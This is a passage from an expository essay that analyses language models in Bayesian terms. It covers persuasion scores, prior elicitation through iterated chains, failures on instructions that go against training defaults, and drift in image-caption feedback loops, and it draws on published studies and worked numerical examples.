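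Du and colleagues wrote questions about 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. For each kind, they used 50 real names, 50 invented names and 600 short contexts, some false. They tested six open Pythia models, whose training data is public. Contexts that mentioned the name in the question were more persuasive than others for nearly all kinds of fact. For one mid-sized model, real names were significantly less susceptible to context than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell somewhat as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data (a rank correlation of −0.23). These results fit the idea that familiarity strengthens a prior, but familiarity explains only a small part of the variation.

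The persuasion score measures how much a context changes the model's answer, not whether the model adopts the answer in the context. If a context names Tagalog as Austria's official language and the model switches from German to Spanish, the score is high even though the context did not persuade the model. This may be why the score agreed only loosely with actual persuasion. Contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than the others for 59% of the open questions and 34% of the yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues also approximated each answer by its first token, which can confuse answers that begin with the same token.

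In *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), Nguyen, Du and colleagues add a direction by choosing a target distribution σ, usually a single answer. Their targeted persuasion score is

ρ = W(p(·|q), σ) − W(p(·|c, q), σ)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. The researcher sets the cost of moving from each answer to each other answer. With a single target answer, all the probability has to move there, so W is the average cost from the model's answers to the target. If every wrong answer costs 1, ρ is simply the increase in the target's probability. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost to the difference between two ratings divided by 9. A change from 2 to 4 then counts as progress toward 9, even if the model never answers 9.

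The score can detect changes that leave the most probable answer unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, placing the negative one in each of the ten positions. The negative review lowered the score more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle, but the most probable ratings did not show this pattern. In another test, a model rated sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right political scale. Adding the experts' detailed definitions moved its ratings toward the experts' by an average of only 0.011 for social issues and 0.016 for economic ones. Adding five labelled examples moved the economic ratings slightly away from the experts'.

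Targeted scores also depend on the probability a model gives the target before it sees the context. If that probability is already 90%, the model can gain at most 0.1 on the simplest version, however closely it follows the context. The choice of costs can also produce odd results. In the version for film ratings, moving answers that are not on the scale has zero cost, so a context that makes the model refuse to give a rating looks like complete success. The method needs a finite list of answers, which free text does not have.

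Measuring the shift in log-odds avoids the ceiling, since log-odds have no upper limit. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up these shifts as a model reads successive pieces of evidence. After 16 pieces, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.37 decibels toward the truth, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39 decibels, a factor of about 1.4. A small shift may be the right response when a model already learned a finding in training, because it has less to learn from seeing it again, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Claude Opus 5 gives too little weight to the evidence.

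### One small data set, two rankings

Suppose two models estimate the widths of fish from pictures. Without a picture, both models' answers average 30 mm, but Model A's vary a lot and Model B's vary very little. Assume each model's answers follow a bell curve whose standard deviation stays the same when a picture is added. The KL measure is then the squared shift in the average divided by twice the squared standard deviation.

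| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer without a picture | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Average answer for a 20 mm fish | 22 mm | 26 mm |
| Average answer for a 40 mm fish | 38 mm | 34 mm |
| Spread of answers | 8 mm | 2 mm |
| Slope | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prior weight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion score of either picture | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Model A follows the picture twice as closely as Model B as measured by slope, but its persuasion score is only a quarter of Model B's. Model B's average moves only 4 mm, but its persuasion score is higher because it almost never gave its new answers without the picture, whereas Model A often answered 38 mm without it. A targeted score that uses the true width as its target is almost the same for both models. For the 40 mm fish, the picture brings Model A's answers closer to the true width by 4.2 mm on average and Model B's by 4.0 mm.

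These numbers don't establish override, because they don't account for the quality of the input. Suppose both models read widths from pictures with a typical error of 4 mm, and their answers without a picture reflect their priors. Bayes' rule then calls for a slope of 64/(64+16) = 0.8 for Model A and 4/(4+16) = 0.2 for Model B. Model A therefore gives the picture the right weight. Model B has the higher prior weight but still follows the picture twice as much as its narrow prior justifies.

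### Chains that reveal the prior

Whether a model has overridden its input thus depends on its prior, but asking a chatbot a question without any input does not always reveal the prior it uses when given input. Another way to find the prior is to run a chain, in which each answer is used to generate the next input. If the model samples from its posterior, the convergence theorem implies that its answers should eventually follow its prior. Zhu and Griffiths used this method to study GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. In the coin task, GPT-4 was given the number of heads in ten tosses and predicted the number in another hundred. A computer then simulated ten tosses of a coin with the predicted share of heads, and the result became the input for the next step. By the end, most answers were close to 0% or 100%. If this U-shaped distribution is GPT-4's prior, it gives most of its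 probability to coins that almost always land on the same side. That is an odd prior for coins, though chains run with people have produced a similar shape.

Zhu and Griffiths tested a recovered prior more directly in a task about genes and proteins. GPT-4 read how many DNA fragments had an active gene with and without a certain protein, and judged how strongly the protein and the background conditions influenced the gene. After running the chains, they asked for judgments about new counts and compared them with the predictions of a Bayesian model that used either the recovered prior or a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein activated the gene, the recovered prior reduced the typical prediction error from 0.21 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the correlation from 0.85 to 0.86. When the protein suppressed the gene, the correlation rose from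 0.72 to 0.79, but the error rose from 0.26 to 0.27.

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's prior, but such a small improvement is weak support for that conclusion. The test may have been insensitive, because each judgment was based on two groups of 8 to 32 fragments, which is enough evidence that a prior would have little influence.

A later study, Yan, Zhu and Zhu's *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), got a clearer result from a test that used less evidence. It used a game in which one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. For each of 20 models, the study ran 270 chains of 30 steps from nine starting values. GPT-4.1 then played the game after seeing only one earlier exchange. The recovered prior predicted its choices with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.161 for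 a uniform prior. But a prior based on how people play did nearly as well, with an error of 0.127, so the test supports the general location of the recovered prior more than its exact shape.

Chains can also work with sentences. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, so it has no built-in way to write a sentence from scratch. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, repeatedly hid one token of a sentence and let BERT replace it. Replacing the tokens in a fixed order can give results that depend on the order, because BERT learned each gap-filling task separately and its probabilities for different gaps may not fit together into one distribution over sentences. Choosing the gap at random at each step makes the chain settle into a single distribution.

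The chains also got stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two remained. Some chains repeated a sentence for 5,000 epochs, where an epoch is as many replacements as the sentence has tokens. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore restarted each chain from blanks with a probability of one in a thousand per epoch. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs and then kept one sentence in every 500. In the 5,000 sentences they collected, the ranking of words by frequency correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text. The sentences contained somewhat too many nouns and too few verbs, and people found them a little less natural than sentences from Wikipedia. For BERT, the chains recover something close to the training distribution, but they need far more than 12 steps.

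Chatbots also give inconsistent answers. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) uses chains in which a language model repeatedly redraws one detail of a description, such as a cat's age, given the others. Such a chain has a single stationary distribution if every value always has a nonzero probability. But that distribution is a compromise between the model's answers to different partial questions, and the model may have no prior that agrees with all of them.

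### Chains of a model that does not sample

The U-shaped coin prior has another possible explanation. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, consider a model that has no prior and repeats the share of heads it has seen. After seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts 70 in a hundred. If k of the last ten tosses were heads, the next ten come from a coin with a k/10 chance of heads. The number of heads varies randomly until it reaches 0 or 10, then stays there, because a coin with a 0% or 100% chance of heads lands the same way every time.

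Every chain therefore ends at one extreme or the other, and together the end points look like a U-shaped prior. If the chains started with five heads, more than half would be stuck at an extreme within 12 steps. This is an extreme case of the maximisers described earlier, whose chains may not end at their prior.

If one step gives k heads in ten tosses, the expected number in the next ten is also k. A chain that starts with seven heads therefore has a 70% chance of ending at all heads, and one that starts with three has a 30% chance. The long-run results of a chain that samples from a posterior would not depend on its starting value, so Cui and Yu propose running chains from different starting values and comparing where they end.

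Cui and Yu tried this on six models. GPT-4o-mini's end points depended on the start just as the formula predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start, a much more natural belief about coins, and Llama 3.1 70B settled toward the low end. In a second task, where the models predicted how long a man of a given age would live, all six passed the check. Whether a model samples or calculates can therefore depend on the task. Cui and Yu did not test the GPT-4 model that Zhu and Griffiths used, so its U-shaped prior remains doubtful but not refuted. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, and comparing the end points of these three groups would help resolve that doubt.

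If a chain fails the check, it isn't sampling from a posterior, hasn't had time to settle, or both. Passing is weaker evidence, because a chain can pass for other reasons. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every start, apparently because the model avoids predicting zero heads, so the chains can leave zero heads but not all heads. Cui and Yu do not take this as a belief that coins always land heads.

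A model that always reports its best estimate would also pass this test, but it would distort the result. In the money game, Yan and colleagues showed the model at each step how the players had divided 75 dollars, then asked it to predict a single fraction. Suppose a model's prior carried as much weight as ten dollars of this evidence, and the model always gave its posterior average. The chains would settle around the right value from any start, but their spread would be only about 70% of the prior's true spread.

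### A protocol

Because the measures fail in different ways, researchers can check them against one another. For example, a language model might be asked to estimate a fish's width from a gauge reading when the prompt states the gauge's typical error.

The researcher first asks the model to estimate the width of a fish without giving it a reading, starting a new conversation each time and wording the question in several ways. The average and spread of the answers are a first estimate of μ0 and σ0. If the model gives the same number every time, as tuned chatbots often do, the researcher can learn little about the prior from the spread, and asking for many plausible widths in one response may work better.

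The model then receives readings from gauges of known quality, for instance with errors of 2, 4 and 8 mm. Each reading needs a new conversation, or the earlier trials will form a second prior, as they did in BayesBench. Some prompts should describe a perfect gauge. Any slope below 1 in those trials comes from something other than a reasonable use of the prior, such as a tendency to avoid extreme numbers.

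The researcher then fits a slope for each gauge and compares it with λ from the fish formula, using the gauge's error as σx. For a prior with a spread of 4 mm, the table gives the expected results for a Bayesian model and for one that underuses its input (likelihood exponent β = 0.5). The last two columns apply to chains that start 20 mm above the prior mean.

| Gauge error | Slope, Bayes | Slope, β = 0.5 | Distance left after 3 steps, Bayes | Distance left after 3 steps, β = 0.5 |
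|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.80 | 0.67 | 10.2 mm | 5.9 mm |
| 4 mm | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.5 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 8 mm | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.2 mm | less than 0.1 mm |

If the slopes are too low for every gauge but a single β fits them all, the model may be consistently underusing its input. Its prior may also be narrower than its answers without a reading suggested, because halving σ0² lowers the slopes exactly as a β of 0.5 does. If each gauge needs a different β, the model may be ignoring the stated errors. When the answers are separate options, the researcher can vary the prior odds and the strength of the evidence independently and fit an exponent to each, which distinguishes an underused input from an overused prior.

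The last step is to run chains in which a computer adds a random gauge error to the model's answer and presents the result as the next reading, again in a new conversation. At every step, the average distance from the prior mean should shrink to its previous value multiplied by the fitted slope. The 2 mm gauge is best for this, because with the others almost no distance remains to measure after three steps. The chains should start both above and below the mean and use the same sampling settings as the earlier trials. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that repeated rephrasing can either settle into a few recurring sentences or keep producing new ones, depending partly on the sampling temperature and the first sentence.

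If the chains drift faster or slower than the slope predicts, the pull toward the prior probably differs between ordinary and unusual widths. If they settle somewhere other than the average answer the model gives without a reading, either that average did not reflect the prior the model used in the chains, or a small constant error built up over the steps.

The speed of drift is a safer measure than the final distribution because, in this task, a model that samples from its posterior approaches the prior mean at the same average rate as one that always reports its best estimate. GPT-4o-mini's coin chains spread out to the two extremes, but their average stayed close to where it started, which implies a prior weight of about zero.

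## Instructions that run against training habits

A request for something rare conflicts with a model's output prior. If the model follows requests roughly according to p(x) × p(c|x)^β, its failures should show four patterns.

Failures should be more common when the requested output is more unusual, even if the instructions are equally clear. Suppose a request fits the desired output 10,000 times better than the usual one, and the model has a β of 0.5. If the model normally produces the usual output 10 times as often as the desired one, it should comply 91% of the time. If it normally produces the usual output 1,000 times as often, it should comply only 9% of the time. With a β of 1, the rates would be 99.9% and 91%.

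When models fail at these instructions, their errors should also tend toward the kind of output that was common in training. For example, a model asked for a text with exactly three typos should fail more often by writing clean text than by making seven typos.

Restating an instruction in a different way should help more than emphasising it. If two descriptions of a picture each favour it 100 to 1 over an alternative, and the ways of misreading them are unrelated, together they favour it 10,000 to 1. Putting one description in capitals adds little information beyond showing that the user means it. This reasoning assumes that the model already makes full use of the description. If it doesn't, even repeating the description word for word might help.

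Finally, a request should lose influence each time an intermediate step restates it, unless the original is passed along too. In the earlier fish example, each step kept 80% of the distance from the prior mean, so about a tenth of the distance was left after ten steps. If every step also includes the original, and the weights are 40% for the original, 40% for the latest version and 20% for the prior, the distance levels off at two thirds of its starting value.

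### Ciphers with improbable answers

Simple ciphers provide the cleanest test of the first prediction because the instruction is the same for every message and only one answer is right. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models, because they learn by predicting the next token, will give probable answers more accurately than improbable ones, even in tasks where probability should not matter. In a shift cipher, each letter stands for another one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

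Reasoning reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports tests of OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Answer probability also affected its performance when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped articles with the words before them. In all four tasks, it tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

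These results support the prediction but not the simplest form of the formula. Under a known cipher, every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a model that merely discounted the evidence would still decode every message correctly. The model must be making decoding errors that leave some letters uncertain, and the prior then determines which candidate it chooses. As with the noisy impression of a fish, favoring common possibilities, in this case ordinary sentences, would make an unreliable decoder more accurate on average.

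### Proverbs with new endings

An older example of the conflict comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In Memo Trap, a task by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, the model has to give a well-known phrase a new ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with a word other than "fonder". *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that in most model families, performance fell steadily as the models got larger. Presumably, a larger model has learned the phrase better and so gives a new ending a lower prior probability. The task may overstate the failures, because a model that chose the familiar word could have continued to a longer ending that was new.

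*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the decline reversed in sufficiently large models on six of the prize's eleven tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, the curves for all the tasks became U-shaped or flat. A Bayesian explanation is that the models' understanding of instructions eventually improved faster than their knowledge of the familiar answer. But the same theory could have explained a continued decline, because model size changes both the prior and the use of the evidence, so scaling curves only weakly support it.

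### Requests for unconventional answers

Chatbots learn from example answers that are correct, tidy and well formatted. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) collected 1,012 prompts that go against these conventions, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models graded the answers and agreed with human experts about 98% of the time in a validation test. The table gives the English scores, in percent, of three models from 2025.

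| What the prompt calls for | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that all the listed answers are wrong | 60 | 30 | 66 |
| Text with deliberate mistakes | 84 | 84 | 68 |
| Code without comments | 84 | 80 | 85 |
| Advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 73 | 47 | 72 |
| A set number of wrong quiz answers | 75 | 90 | 33 |
| An unexpected question about a familiar kind of problem | 65 | 62 | 63 |
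| Following instructions that change partway through | 78 | 61 | 78 |
| Answers based on a text with false facts | 77 | 85 | 76 |

The best model overall, o3, averaged 76% across the two languages. Later models have improved on this only slightly. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3% for GPT-5.2, none of which is among the newest models. Differences of a few points may come from the testing procedure, since GPT-5 averaged 75% in the original study and 78.9% in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026).

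These scores show that models often fail at unconventional requests, but they don't show that models fail at them more often than at equally clear conventional ones, because the benchmark has no matched set of conventional requests. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compare it with IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions that a program can check, and find that Qwen3-235B-Instruct drops from fifth place on IFEval to fifteenth on theirs. But the tasks differ in more than how conventional they are. For example, putting exactly two typos in one sentence and three in the next requires careful counting, which would be difficult even for a model with no preference for clean text.

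Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on its wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), the best open model followed 92% of the original IFEval instructions, but followed all ten related versions of an instruction only 71% of the time. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 44%, so the failures cluster on particular instructions. A fair test of the first prediction would need several wordings of each request, both common and rare.

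Some of the prompts omit the instruction that the model is supposed to follow. In one, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question is how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and the prompt includes no instruction to report errors. On a similar problem about the weight of a cup, Claude 4 Opus calculated the correct answer of 75 grams and identified it as missing from the options, but chose 45. The model used the evidence correctly, but its choice followed the assumption that a user who lists four options wants one of them, which is usually true. Low scores on such prompts are closer to weak conditioning than to override.

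### What the wrong answers look like

The published errors from Inverse IFEval mostly lean toward conventional answers, which fits the second prediction. ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 was told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, but it answered all five correctly. GPT-OSS-120B was supposed to misspell six adjectives in a passage but changed far fewer. It also wrote a numbered list of high-protein foods when told to avoid bullet points, though a lenient reader might accept numbers.

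Other errors departed from normal text more than the instructions required. Claude 4 Opus put four typos in a sentence that should have had three. Told to add the letter b to the end of every word, it turned "unify" into "unifytb". The model seems to have accepted these instructions but made mistakes in carrying them out. Zhang, Lei and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations and did not count how many errors were of each kind.

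The altered-picture tests described earlier do provide such a count, and most of the errors matched the familiar version. Despite the doubts about the models' counting, this supports the second prediction better than the benchmark's examples do.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

The fourth prediction concerns requests that pass through intermediate steps. Conversations come close to this when the user supplies details gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only in later turns reveals how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt.

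Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the request was split across a conversation than when the model got it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for writing code fell from 97 to 68. Performance fell even though the model could make several attempts during a conversation, which ended as soon as one was correct. When Laban and colleagues put the same pieces in a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the request was not the main cause of the loss.

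The models could still do the tasks. For each request, Laban and colleagues compared the best and worst of ten runs, using the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best runs scored only 16% lower in conversations, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice did not solve the problem. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

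All of the user's messages remain available to the model in these conversations, so they are not a pure chain of restatements. The model adds its own answers to those messages. Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a complete solution too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too much on that solution.

A Bayesian reader would not treat its own answer as evidence of what the user wants, because the answer contains no new information about that. Suppose the usual reading of a request is four times as probable as an unusual one, and a later message favours the unusual one 20 to 1. The unusual reading should then lead by 5 to 1. But if the model has already written an answer that assumes the usual reading, and treats that answer as 10 to 1 evidence for it, the model in effect counts its prior twice and the usual reading stays ahead by 2 to 1.

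Laban and colleagues also tested what happens when the user repeats the original information. They did this for two models on four of the tasks:

| Conversation | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 87 | 93 |
| All pieces in one message | 84 | 91 |
| One piece per turn | 50 | 59 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 67 | 77 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every time | 62 | 65 |

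Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, as predicted. The final message contained the same information as the list that produced scores of 84 and 91 in a fresh conversation, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come mostly from the earlier turns. Supplying the original again therefore helps, but starting a new conversation with the complete request helps more because it also removes the failed attempts.

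The models in this experiment are from 2025 or earlier, but somewhat newer ones still have trouble with long exchanges. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, ByteDance Seed's 2026 results are 59.5% for GPT-5.2, 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The results don't include single-message versions of the same tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation.

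### Restoring a cat to its original size

Image editing is closer to a true chain, since each edited picture becomes the input for the next edit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, started with a picture of a cat beside a table and gave the image model Nano Banana three instructions in turn. The first, to make the cat twice as large, worked. The second, to add a mouse, produced the mouse but also shrank the cat to roughly its original size. The third was to restore the cat to its original size, but the model enlarged it to at least its size after the first edit, and the mouse disappeared.

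Wu and colleagues infer that the model relied on only the latest picture and the latest instruction. If so, it had no information about the cat's original size, and the word "restore" may have implied that the current size was wrong. The best response was to leave the cat unchanged, but finding this out required comparing the latest picture with the first.

To carry out the third instruction reliably, the model would need the first picture, the latest picture, and the list of instructions. The first picture shows the cat's original size relative to the table, and the latest picture shows the mouse. The instructions show that the user asked for the mouse and for the larger cat, but not for the cat to shrink in the second edit. A written note of the cat's height relative to the table could replace the first picture, unless the user also wanted the original face or fur back.

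The model thus lacked evidence of the cat's correct size, so getting it wrong was not necessarily an override. Missing evidence does not explain why the mouse disappeared, because the mouse was plainly visible in the latest picture. A bias toward ordinary pictures of cats might explain it, but one sequence of edits cannot establish that.

Keeping earlier pictures available may not be enough either. Wu and colleagues had the same model fill a four-panel comic page one panel at a time. By the third step, a girl's expression in the first panel had changed, although the instruction concerned a different panel. They attribute this to the model encoding and redrawing the entire page each time, and suggest copying untouched areas from the earlier picture. *Banana100* (2026), a study of repeated copying with Nano Banana Pro, also reports that the model fails to reuse clean earlier images. An early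 mistake can also persist. *From Scale to Speed* (2026) describes an editor that failed to turn a pair of trousers black, so every later edit started from the uncorrected picture.

### Repetition, emphasis and new evidence

No experiment described so far directly compares independent restatements with emphasis, so the third prediction has only indirect support. The conversation results count against its strictest form. Repeating information already in the conversation raised GPT-4o's score by 18 points, although an ideal reader would have gained nothing from the repetition. The model must have underused the earlier messages, so repetition can help when a model underuses information as well as when it misreads it.

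Repeating an instruction does not restore lost information. In the *Banana100* experiments, picture quality still declined over successive edits when every prompt included a request to remove noise. The request described what the user wanted in general terms, but it could not supply the details lost from the original picture.

The clock study tested two kinds of restatement. Describing the hands in words did not help, but a drawing of the dials did. This suggests that a second description helps if the model can interpret it without failing for the same reason it failed on the first. However, a drawing also gives more precise information, which may be why it helped.

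A direct test would ask for the same rare output in four ways: once, once in capitals, twice in identical words, and twice in different forms that the model is known to interpret equally well on their own. If the restatements are independent and the model combines them by Bayes' rule, using both forms should shift the log-odds of that output by the sum of the shifts each form produces alone. Capitals and identical repetition should add less than a second form does.

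### Is following instructions a kind of inference?

The main objection to this approach is that an instruction is not a noisy clue about a hidden cause. A viewer estimating the width of a fish has a true width to infer, but a model asked for code without comments only has to do as it is told, and developers can train this skill like any other. A model could learn to leave out comments on request and still include them when nobody mentions them, which would remove the failure without changing the output prior.

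Several results fit this objection. In the clock study, two image generators with equally strong preferences for 10:10 differed greatly in how well they followed requests. In Inverse IFEval, four of five models scored around 90% or higher when Zhang, Lei and colleagues kept the best of 32 answers to each question. They take this as a sign that suitable training could bring large gains. These scores are probably too high, because a grader with even a small error rate has 32 chances to accept a bad answer. But they suggest the models can often produce what the prompt requires.

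Wizwand's *Instruction Following Evaluation on IFEval Inverse*, a page that collects benchmark results, shows Qwen3-30B's score rising from 49.2% to 83.7% after additional training. It does not describe the training examples, so they may have closely resembled the test tasks.

The uneven scores in the table are a more serious problem for the Bayesian account. Claude 4 Opus gave the requested number of wrong quiz answers 90% of the time but noticed faulty multiple-choice questions only 30% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 33% and 66%. If each model had a single β for all instructions, and both models had similar priors, the same kinds of request should be hard for both. The reversal is easier to explain if these are separate skills that each model has practiced to different degrees. Differences in honesty training could also contribute, since a model may resist giving false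 answers for reasons other than their rarity.

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the theory allows training to remove a failure while the model's default remains. Teaching a model to obey an instruction makes the instruction stronger evidence about which output should follow, and the output prior can stay the same. Guidance and context-aware decoding have a similar effect during sampling.

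This reply makes the theory harder to test, because if every kind of instruction may have its own strength, the theory can fit any table of scores. It can still be tested by comparing requests of the same kind. When practice and clarity are equal, requests that go against a stronger default should fail more often. The cipher results show this pattern, but they do not settle the matter, because models have probably practised decoding mainly on ordinary sentences, and greater skill with such sentences would produce the same difference.

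An experiment could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the default's strength. Researchers could train a small model on invented topics, each with a common answer and a rare one. Without instructions, the common answer would appear 90% of the time for half of the topics and 99.9% of the time for the others. The model would also see a clear instruction to give the rare answer, with the same number of examples for each topic, until it always obeyed. The researchers would then test it with misspelled versions of the instruction that it had never seen.

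If the model treats a misspelled instruction as 100-to-1 evidence for the rare answer, it should give that answer 92% of the time on topics with the weaker default and 9% of the time on topics with the stronger one. If following instructions is a separate skill, the model either recognises the misspelled instruction and obeys it, or fails to recognise it and falls back on its default. If it recognised the instruction half the time, it would give the rare answer 55% of the time on the first set of topics and 50% on the second. The errors would be common answers in both cases, but the two accounts differ in how steeply obedience falls as the default gets stronger.

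## Feeding outputs back into a fixed model

Feeding a generative model's outputs back in as inputs creates the same kind of chain as people redrawing one another's pictures. The model's weights stay fixed, and it keeps no memory of earlier rounds. If the convergence theorem applied, the outputs would gradually stop depending on the starting input and drift toward the model's output prior. Many loops do stop depending on their starting input, but it is much harder to show that they end at the prior.

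Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built a loop from two open models. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. They started with 100 prompts, which a search procedure had chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They ran each prompt at seven temperatures, which set the randomness of LLaVA's word choice, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

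In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Milton follows one run that began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents during peace negotiations. The first picture showed a man in a suit against a background of newsprint. The 34th showed a classical library, and the last showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals or cities at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music".

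The researchers measured drift by converting each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and calculating the distance between texts, where 0 is the same meaning and about 1 is no relation. After 100 rounds, the descriptions were 0.85 to 0.87 away from their starting prompts. The starting prompts were about 0.90 away from one another, so little connection to the start remained. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.3 increased the change per round from about 0.13 to 0.22 but barely affected the total distance. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the prompts mentioned things that a picture can't show, such as a story in a forgotten language.

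### The caption as a bottleneck

Hintze and colleagues also paired four image generators with four captioning models and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the descriptions changed per round, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%.

This difference makes sense if the caption carries less information than any other part of the loop. A picture contains tens of thousands of pixels, but the image generator receives at most 50 words about it and has to fill in whatever the caption leaves out. In the next round, the captioning model has no information about which details were added. If the generator adds a lighthouse to the background of a harbour and the next caption begins with the lighthouse, it may become the subject of the next picture.

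The percentages are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. Hintze and colleagues measured change in the captions, so a captioning model that varies its wording more would show more drift even if the pictures stayed the same. The image generators were also closely related. One of them, SSD-1B, is a smaller model distilled from Stable Diffusion XL, and the choice of generator might have mattered more in a more varied set. About 85% of the variance was between runs of the same pair of models. The analysis also covers only the size of each step, not where the runs ended.

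Longer captions test the explanation more directly, because they should slow the drift if the caption is the bottleneck. Hintze and colleagues tried this with a generator that accepts prompts of up to 512 tokens. They found that distances between long descriptions are not comparable with distances between short ones, so they could not say whether the drift slowed. Counting the original objects that remain in the pictures would avoid this problem.

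### Twelve motifs

Hintze and colleagues got the number 12 from k-means, a method that divides data into any requested number of groups. More groups always fit the data better, so they used the "elbow" rule, which picks the number beyond which adding groups improves the fit only slightly. This procedure can return a number even when the data have no natural groups.

Hintze and colleagues found between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each temperature separately, but only 12 when they analysed all temperatures together. If the loop had exactly 12 attractors, no single temperature should have more than 12. They interpret the lower combined number as evidence that different temperatures lead to the same places. The pictures support that conclusion, since the same motifs appear at every temperature, but the exact number depends heavily on the method.

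The groups are also less uniform than the paper's description of "nearly identical visuals" suggests. One group, lighthouses by the sea, is narrow, but another combines natural landscapes with animals, and a third combines domestic scenes with food. Sorting the first-round descriptions in the same way would help show how much the variety shrank.

It is also unclear how long the motifs last. The paper says that in runs of 1,000 rounds, the picture reached after 100 rounds seemed to keep recurring, but that nobody analysed this systematically. Its limitations section mentions occasional transitions between motifs. In the news release that Milton reproduces, Hintze says the motifs are very stable once the loops converge, but that over a thousand images "they rear off". Some runs suddenly switched to another generic motif after several hundred rounds.

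These statements are consistent if the motifs are long-lasting but not permanent. The mix of motifs at round 100 may then differ from the eventual mix. Suppose a run showing a lighthouse has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of switching to a cathedral, and a run showing a cathedral has a 1 in 250 chance of switching to a lighthouse. If half the runs start with each motif, 38% will show a cathedral after 100 rounds, but only 20% will eventually. Most runs would keep the same motif for all 100 rounds.

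The most important comparison missing from Hintze and colleagues' paper is with what the models produce when nobody gives them a subject. One could have Stable Diffusion XL generate pictures from an empty prompt, have LLaVA describe them with the same instruction, and check whether lighthouses and cathedrals are as common as at the end of the loops. The paper's explanation, that the loops move toward outputs the training data made highly probable, is plausible but untested. The instruction might also be responsible, because a model told to be vivid and artistic in every round may keep adding storms and dramatic light. Asking for plain descriptions would test this.

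### Pairs of objects and vague beginnings

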